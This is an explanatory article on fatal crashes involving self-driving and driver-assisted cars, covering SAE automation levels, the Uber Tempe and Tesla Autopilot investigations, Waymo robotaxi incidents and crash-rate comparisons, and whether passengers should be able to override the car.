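# Fatal self-driving car crashes and whether passengers should be able to override the car

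## What self-driving means and what a passenger can control

A self-driving car uses software to steer and control its speed for long stretches while nobody has a hand on the wheel. Some belong to private owners, who must keep watching the road. Others are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver aboard. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had a fleet of 3,000 cars and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

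People have died in crashes of cars that were steering themselves. Those deaths raise the question of which decisions, if any, the person inside a self-driving car should be able to change. The answer depends largely on whether that person is there as a driver or as a passenger.

### Drivers and passengers

Carmakers and regulators mostly sort these cars by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International.

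| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts if the system cannot go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Ordinary car |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Tesla Autopilot |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | Driver, when prompted | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
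| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System | None on the road |

The important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. A chart from SAE International (2021) labels features at Level 2 and below "driver support features" and describes those at Level 3 and above as features that "can drive the vehicle". The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is a driver who has to supervise the software and correct it, while the person in a robotaxi is a passenger who doesn't have to watch the road.

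The system's design determines these roles, regardless of what the person in the seat does. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver and is neglecting that role. The automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change level during a trip.

Level 3 is a rare and awkward middle case. Mercedes-Benz's *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan* (2021) describes a "fallback-ready user" who may look away from the road but must take control when the system prompts them to. The feature sold poorly. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), such systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. BMW is withdrawing its version from the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz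 to do much the same.

Headlines use "self-driving" for all of these, and product names add to the confusion. Tesla sells a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, stresses that this system needs constant human supervision. Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. A report of a death in a "self-driving Tesla" could therefore concern a driver who failed to watch the road or a car with no driver.

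The safety record of Level 2 cars is a poor guide to the safety of robotaxis, and vice versa, because Level 2 relies on a driver to catch the software's mistakes. When the software makes a fatal mistake, the driver has usually failed to catch it, so the crash is partly evidence about human attention. Software that often errs can still have a decent record if alert drivers keep correcting it. Nobody aboard a robotaxi has that job, so its record reflects the automated driving system, along with the company's remote staff and the behavior of other road users.

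Test cars with a safety driver are harder to classify. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018 was a prototype for a driverless service, but an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it, so the crash should be studied with those of supervised cars.

### The driving loop

Driving software works in a loop that repeats many times a second. For example, a robotaxi might be driving at 30 miles an hour in the right-hand lane of a city street, with one passenger in the back seat. A line of cones slants across the lane ahead, and a worker stands behind it. A van is pulling alongside on the left.

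The loop begins with cameras, and in most robotaxis also radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), recording the scene and the distance to the things in it. The software then classifies each object, for example as a cone, a person or a van. The next step, prediction, depends on this classification, because a cone will stay where it is, a person may step sideways, and a van will probably hold its speed.

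The software then plans a path. It compares options, such as braking and waiting, merging ahead of the van or merging behind it, and scores them for collision risk, traffic law and progress toward the destination. Finally, it converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure. By then the scene has changed a little, and the loop starts again. Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs, which makes the steps harder to separate, but the steps are still a practical way to describe where in the process a crash began.

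An error in an early step affects the later ones. If the software mistakes the worker for a post, it will predict that the worker will stay put, and the planner will leave too little room. The later steps can also fail when the earlier ones have worked. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports at least 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into closed stretches of highway. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gave two possible causes. In some situations the system did not detect the closure signs, which is a fault of sensing or classification. In others it gave priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a fault of planning. A passenger in the back seat could not have told which fault had occurred, because the car would be heading into a closed road either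 way.

SAE International calls the work of driving the "dynamic driving task". An earlier version of its definition (SAE International, 2016) excluded the "strategic aspects" of driving, meaning the decisions whether, when and where to travel. A robotaxi company can therefore take over the whole driving task and still leave those decisions to the customer.

### Remote assistance

If traffic cones stand at an odd angle and the software cannot tell which lane they close, a Waymo car sends a question to an employee at a remote center, who looks at live camera feeds and a 3D model of the scene. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses nearly this example. The employee can mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path. The software checks the advice against current sensor data and may reject it. In one Waymo video, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was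 about to enter it.

Remote advice can help a car that is waiting at the cones, but it comes too late for one that is about to hit them, so the employee is not a second driver. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, and it says they do not monitor cars continuously. The signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds one way from American centers and 250 from those abroad, but the whole exchange, including the time a person needs to look and answer, takes seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 13 meters every second.

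Companies differ in how much control their remote staff have over a vehicle. Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that employees of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Waymo, Zoox, Motional and May Mobility described their staff similarly. Tesla wrote in its reply, which the senator's office published with Interiano's, that an employee may drive a car remotely as a last resort, taking control only at 2 miles an hour or less and never exceeding 10. Waymo has a tool that can move a stranded car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's riders can also ask for help and talk to an employee over an audio link.

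How much the cars depend on this help is unknown, because all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked declined to say how often their cars use it. The software also doesn't always reject bad advice. The same office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote employee supplied incorrect information. The BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* describes a 2021 case in which remote staff gave the wrong guidance to a Waymo carrying a passenger. The car twice drove off as roadside help approached, and an employee eventually got in and drove it. An industry consortium, AVSC (2026), has since issued voluntary guidance on training and assessing remote staff.

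### The minimal risk condition

Sometimes neither the software nor the remote staff can find a way forward, and the car has to stop somewhere. Engineers call this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 system may hand the problem to the driver, but a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* says this happens when the car malfunctions or is about to leave the area or conditions its developer built it for. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars also do this when the link to remote staff fails, typically by pulling off to the side of the road.

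A "minimal" risk condition can leave more risk than the word suggests. A contributor to the blog of Stanford CIS (2022), a law and technology center, recalls having proposed a ranking of places that might qualify, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Under SAE International's standard, the stopping place can vary with the failure and the circumstances. The robotaxi at the cones could stop in the live lane, at the curb just before the closure, or on a side street beyond it. If the driving computer itself has failed, it can't choose among these options. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) treats this as a separate case, in which a fallback outside the driving system has to limit the harm.

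A stopped car is also an obstacle for everyone else. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they also sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that the answers were delayed. A contributor to Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis.

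### Five kinds of passenger control

The passenger in the back seat has now noticed the cones, and what she can do depends on which controls the company has given her. There are five possible controls, described here roughly from weakest to strongest.

The mildest form of control is choosing the destination and route. If the passenger spots the closure from two blocks away, she can send the car down a parallel street or ask to get out at the next corner. These are strategic decisions outside the driving task, and the system still does all the driving. This control is little help once the cones are 30 meters away, because any new route starts in the lane the car is already in.

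A stop request, which current robotaxis offer, lets her end the ride but leaves the system to decide where and how to stop. The car may brake and pull over before the closure, or it may merge behind the van, pass the worker and stop a hundred meters further on. In the second case, it could look to her as though the button had done nothing.

An immediate emergency stop removes the delay. The car brakes at once, in its lane, so by choosing when to stop she has in effect chosen where. Her command overrides the planner whether it was about to merge into a safe gap or drive through the cones. The van's driver and anyone following also have to react to the stop. How immediate the stop is depends on the car's design. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium lists a "Passenger Emergency Stop" among the events to which the driving system itself responds, which leaves the software some control over how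 the car comes to rest.

Full takeover gives her the wheel and pedals. She would have to see the van, judge the gap and steer through it, taking over sensing, prediction and planning as well as steering. This needs controls within her reach. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) defines "manually operated driving controls" as controls for steering or speed that are placed so an occupant can use them in real time, and it notes that nobody inside can drive a car built without them. A passenger in the back of a converted ordinary car would also struggle to take over, because the wheel is a row ahead of her.

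A manufacturer could build a Level 4 car with or without a passenger override, so the SAE levels do not settle whether passengers should have one. In the standard's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 system disengages immediately when the driver asks. A Level 4 passenger may only request disengagement, and may become the driver afterwards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, is stricter, saying that at Level 4 the driver "is not allowed to intervene".

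Unlike the other four, an ethics setting is something she would choose before the trip and could not change at the cones. It would determine how the planner divides risk between the people in the car and the people outside. Suppose the van swerves toward the robotaxi just as the robotaxi reaches the closure, and the robotaxi can either take the hit or steer through the cones toward the worker. Steering toward the worker would score better under a setting that favored occupants and worse under one that favored bystanders. On most trips the setting would change nothing she could notice. In the rare case where it mattered, she would have helped decide who was put in danger, perhaps weeks earlier and without knowing that the worker would be there.

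## Fatal crashes with a human supervising the car

The fullest accounts of deaths in supervised cars come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. It examines the cars' data and, at the end of each investigation, names a "probable cause" and any contributing factors. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

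Each of these cars had a human supervisor with a steering wheel and a brake pedal, so investigators had to explain both the software's failure and the human's in each crash.

### Elaine Herzberg, Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile route through Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of Mill Avenue from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. She was the first pedestrian on record killed by a self-driving car.

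According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, and the system reported no sensor faults during the trip. The problem began at the next step of the driving loop, when the system had to classify what it had detected.

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of its class and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as standing still. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk,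 because Uber's engineers had not allowed for jaywalking. It could still use such a pedestrian's speed to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

It never recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class, and it changed hers repeatedly. NTSB investigators worked out this sequence from Uber's data:

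| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (standing still) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
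| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg spent more than five seconds crossing the road, but the software treated her as a new object each time it changed its classification of her. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so after each change it assumed she was standing still. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane for long enough to track her movement, it assumed she would travel along the lane, parallel to the Uber car. Both predictions wrongly placed her outside the car's path.

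1.5 seconds before impact, the software finally placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking that way, so 0.3 seconds later the plan could no longer work. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection.

### The delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, by design, held back the brakes for the next second. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains this design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, the car began one second of "action suppression", during which the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked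 for another path, and the operator could take over.

The car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber wanted to avoid false alarms, which was a reasonable concern for unfinished software. A car that brakes hard for a hazard that doesn't exist may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, although investigators did not link those collisions to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking could make technical sense, but it objected to combining that delay with not braking for a collision the car could no longer avoid.

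Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which takes about 20 mph off a car's speed every second. Uber capped braking at 7 meters per second squared, or about 0.7 g, and limited how quickly it could build up to 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the cap and had only 1.2 seconds left, so even without the delay it would have hit Herzberg before braking as hard as Uber allowed. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 meters per second cubed, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second.

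The delay was also a poor way to get the operator to intervene, because the car gave no signal when the delay began and sounded the alarm only when it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

### The disabled Volvo system

Volvo had built the XC90 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but these shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

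Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The manufacturer was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the exact numbers are probably optimistic. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, got a similar result with a real XC90 on a closed course. The car either avoided a motorized dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

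After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through newer software that kept an object's history when its class changed and accounted for jaywalking. The NTSB published Uber's claim that this version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

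### The safety driver

Uber's plan for emergencies relied on the operator. She was supposed to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She also had to log unusual events on a tablet, a job that a second employee had done until Uber cut the crew to one person about five months before the crash.

Footage from the car's inward-facing camera shows that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down at the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. On the first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but it recorded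 no interaction with her in the 19 minutes before impact.

She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

An attentive operator would have had longer, between 2 and 4 seconds according to NTSB, to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. She was in plain view for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the streetlights lit her path well enough. But the car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected her, and drivers in a curve usually look along their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the next lane.

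The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Its other contributing factors were Arizona's inadequate oversight of the testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with methamphetamine in her blood at a level that indicates impairment.

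Putting the operator first makes sense, because she was breaking a clear rule and could probably have prevented the death. But complacency was a predictable problem, and Uber had evidence of it. In the ten months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. It had cameras in every car but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. By the night of the crash, Uber had turned off the Volvo's emergency braking, limited its own system's emergency braking, and taken the second employee out of the car, which left one person to watch for failures.

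### Joshua Brown and Jeremy Banner

Two Tesla drivers died in nearly identical crashes in Florida, three years apart. Both were using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping function called Autosteer.

Joshua Brown was driving a Model S near Williston on May 7, 2016, when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway. His car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and the impact sheared off the car's roof. The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). NHTSA's defect investigation found that Brown did not brake, steer or do anything else to avoid the trailer (Habib, *Investigation PE 16-007*).

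NHTSA's reconstruction found that an attentive driver could have seen the trailer for at least seven seconds before the collision. The trade publication New Equipment Digest reported that Brown had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield combined with Brown's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting him disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

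Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach on March 1, 2019, on his usual route to work. It was still almost dark at 6:17 a.m. when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway and began to cross the highway. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that Banner switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact, with the speed set at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and turned on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. For the final 7.7 seconds, the car detected no turning force on the steering wheel. Neither Banner nor the car braked or steered away, and the car gave no collision warning.

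Banner had less time than Brown. Security video shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck started across the southbound lanes only after that. At 69 mph, a car travels a little over 120 meters in four seconds. A driver who reacted quickly might have stopped, and a slower one could at least have reduced the speed of the impact.

The car also measured attention crudely, by sensing force on the steering wheel. This didn't show where a driver was looking, and he could be holding the wheel even when the car sensed no force. The delay before a hands-off warning depended on factors such as the car's speed and the type of road, so the car could sense no force for 7.7 seconds without giving a warning.

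Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. Banner died on a five-mile stretch of highway with 34 side roads and driveways, so traffic could cross his path at many points. He was still able to switch on Autopilot there.

### Walter Huang

Unlike Brown and Banner, who needed to notice a truck that their cars had missed, Walter Huang needed to notice that his car was steering him out of his lane. He was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model X on a freeway in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018, five days after Herzberg's death. A left exit split from the main lanes ahead, and a concrete barrier stood at the end of the paved triangle between them.

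NTSB investigators found that the car began to steer left about seven seconds before impact, while it was following another vehicle. About four seconds before impact, it was inside the triangle and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to speed up toward the 75 mph that Huang had set. It accelerated from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds and hit the barrier. A crash cushion in front of the barrier had collapsed in an earlier accident, and the state had not yet replaced it.

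Huang did not brake or steer, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the final six seconds. A game had been active on his phone. He probably had about six seconds to react, but the first of them would have been ambiguous even to someone watching closely, because a slight drift to the left looks much like ordinary lane-keeping until the car crosses the line. The board listed the software's error first in its probable cause, finding that Autopilot steered the car into the triangle because of the system's limitations and that Huang failed to respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on it.

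### Naibel Benavides

On April 25, 2019, Naibel Benavides, 22, was standing with her boyfriend beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was approaching in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove past a stop sign and a flashing red light at around 60 mph and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides was killed, and her boyfriend survived with serious injuries.

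McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road. Autopilot continued to steer, but pressing the pedal overrides the cruise control, so it would not slow the car while he held the pedal down. Lawyers later argued over how much the override mattered, and in 2025 a federal jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

The hazard was the end of the road, marked by a sign and a light, so a driver looking ahead would have had ample time to stop.

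### Pedestrian deaths with Full Self-Driving

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights. Two pedestrian deaths linked to it are much less well documented than the crashes above.

The first was in Arizona in November 2023. A Tesla Model Y struck Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car on Interstate 17 after an earlier accident. Full Self-Driving was engaged and the sun was low. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system handles sun glare, fog and airborne dust, citing this crash and three nonfatal ones. The agency's summary describes the poor visibility but gives no timeline, so it is unclear from the summary how long Story was visible or what the driver did. Tesla has since settled a lawsuit over her death (Chen, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving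 Full Self-Driving*).

The second crash was on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, at about 2:35 a.m. on October 22, 2026, and the California Highway Patrol is still investigating it. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* reports that, according to police, the man walked from the right shoulder into the path of a Tesla traveling at about 70 mph. The 26-year-old driver told officers that the car was driving itself. His statement is the only evidence of that so far, but it could be checked against the car's logs.

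Dashboard video shows the car braking and veering left before its right front corner hit the man. A second vehicle then appears to have struck him as he lay in the road. Police have not said whether the driver braked and steered, as a supervisor is supposed to, or the software did, which would mean it detected a pedestrian at night but reacted too late. It is also not yet clear how long the man was visible before he reached the car's lane, or whether a faster response would have saved him.

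### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

Three university students died in Anhui province, China, on March 29, 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway. Roadworks had closed their side of the road and diverted traffic onto the other side. The car was traveling at 116 km/h (72 mph) with Xiaomi's Level 2 highway system on.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's logs. At 10:44:24 p.m. the system warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow the car. A second later the driver had taken over and was steering and braking. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at a speed Xiaomi estimated at 97 km/h (60 mph).

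According to these logs, the driver reacted almost immediately, which makes this crash very different from those in Tempe and Florida. At 116 km/h a car travels about 32 meters a second, and Xiaomi's system gave its warning too late for even a quick response to prevent the collision. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks and slowed down before the warning. The system had prompted this driver to put their hands on the wheel about eight minutes earlier. The data come from Xiaomi, whose product was involved, so they are weaker evidence than an independent reconstruction.

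### What the death counts include

NHTSA's most useful count of deaths comes from its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023, in which 29 people died. The 956 crashes include some in which another vehicle hit the Tesla. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

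The same investigation supports a figure of 29 deaths, which covers every crash it reviewed, or 14, which covers only crashes in which the Tesla drove into something. These are not counts of deaths that Autopilot caused, and they don't include other brands or the years since.

Newer reports reach NHTSA under a standing order from 2021. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 notice about renewing these requirements, says that named manufacturers and operators must report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or automated driving systems. A fatal crash must be reported if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, according to *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, PolicyRisk's summary of the notice.

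The 30-second window is wide enough to count a crash in which a driver switched the system off, drove manually for 20 seconds and then ran a red light. A crash would also count if a drunk driver hit a Level 2 car waiting at a junction. The window is this wide so that companies can't leave out crashes in which the software handed back control, or the driver grabbed the wheel, a moment before impact.

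NHTSA has since narrowed the reporting rules for less serious crashes. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. They must still report every death they learn of, so the change should not affect fatality counts. It does, however, make deaths a larger share of reported crashes. A company may also fail to learn that its system was engaged, especially if its cars do not send crash data automatically, so brands with better data links can appear more dangerous than they are.

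Calculating a death rate for each system requires knowing how many miles people drove with it engaged, on comparable roads. Without that figure, a rising number of deaths could mean that the system has become more dangerous or that more people are using it.

### Why both safeguards failed together

In most of the well-documented cases, neither the system nor the supervisor acted in time. Brown, Banner and Huang did nothing to avoid crashing, and their cars didn't brake. In Tempe, the alarm sounded and the operator turned the wheel in the last fifth of a second before impact.

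The human is often least attentive when the software makes a mistake, because long stretches of competent driving by the software lead people to look away. Their lapses therefore coincide more often than they would if they were independent. The car's warnings also depend on its sensors and software. When these miss a trailer or misjudge a pedestrian's path, the car doesn't alert the driver, who may take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found the same problem on a larger scale. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more.

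Fatal crashes are a biased sample, however, because a driver who sees the truck and brakes in time doesn't appear in an NTSB report. These cases can't show how often supervision works, but they do show that having the controls didn't prevent them. Each driver could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering, which is more control than any robotaxi passenger has. Most weren't watching the road, and the driver in Anhui, who responded within about a second of the warning, still hit the barrier at 60 mph.

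## Deaths and dangerous failures involving cars with no driver

By late November 2026, at least three people had died in crashes involving a driverless car. Each crash involved a driverless Waymo, and none of the people killed were riding in it. No official finding attributes these or any other deaths to a driverless car's driving.

### Who struck whom

The first death was in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. A human driver in a speeding Tesla hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. A man in another car died. The Waymo was correctly stopped at the light, so its driving did not cause the crash.

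The same year, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a right turn. A second car then hit the rider and left the scene. The Waymo's part in this crash is harder to rule out, because a car that brakes without good reason can cause the vehicle behind to hit it. No investigator has publicly concluded that the Waymo caused the crash this way.

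The third death was in Dallas on the night of August 7, 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that, according to police, a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a vehicle hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. Both vehicles stopped, and he died in hospital. Waymo said he made contact with the left rear of its car at about 5 mph, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). If that is right, the first impact probably did most of the harm, but the police account is preliminary.

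Several other crashes in 2026 left people badly hurt, and the death count could rise if any of them has since died. In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved across the road into a Waymo, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In Phoenix on November 16, a truck hit a Waymo at a traffic light and pushed it into a second Waymo. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo said the truck was going over 80 mph in a 35 mph zone, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* describes surveillance video that supports the claim that the truck was speeding and the Waymos had stopped.

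Six days later, someone riding in a Waymo in Miami went to hospital after a collision with a police car. Waymo said its car was waiting at a light when another vehicle pushed the police car into it (CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*). Police were still investigating. If Waymo is right, the software made no decision for the passenger to override.

Waymo cars have also hit people themselves. One struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB has opened an investigation. Such cases are a small share of the serious crashes. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious Waymo crashes over several months and judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

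The public record on the three deaths is much less detailed than the NTSB's reconstruction of Elaine Herzberg's death. It consists mostly of statements from police and descriptions from Waymo, which has the best data on what its cars did. The accounts are consistent about who hit whom, but they aren't enough to determine whether a better driver in the Waymo's position would have braked sooner or left more room.

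### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Crash rates are a better guide to how well the software drives than a handful of deaths. The largest data set is Waymo's own, which covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

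Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and compares that with its own record. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a moving or waiting Waymo, regardless of fault. On this measure its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, which works out at about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. They had 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. The reduction varies by type of crash:

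| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's weakest result is for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes. Better driving software should reduce these crashes least, because a car has little control over whether the driver behind it is paying attention.

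Waymo benefits if these numbers look good. Outright fabrication is unlikely, because the company uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, publishes the underlying data, and has had its methods peer reviewed. But it chose the benchmark, so an outside check is valuable.

The best comparison so far is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal in July 2026, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. The main problem was that Waymo has to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They judged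 that only 22 percent of crashes across all companies' Level 4 cars might meet that test.

Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below the human one. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent below the human rate, very close to Waymo's own estimate. In crashes between two vehicles, Waymos rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Their rate of being rear-ended was 40 percent below the human rate, though with so few crashes the true difference could be close to zero. This is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis provoke rear-end crashes by braking oddly.

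The study's crash coding and human benchmark are independent of Waymo, but its mileage figures come from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough data to calculate a rate. Two of the study's authors had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

### How much the benchmark matters

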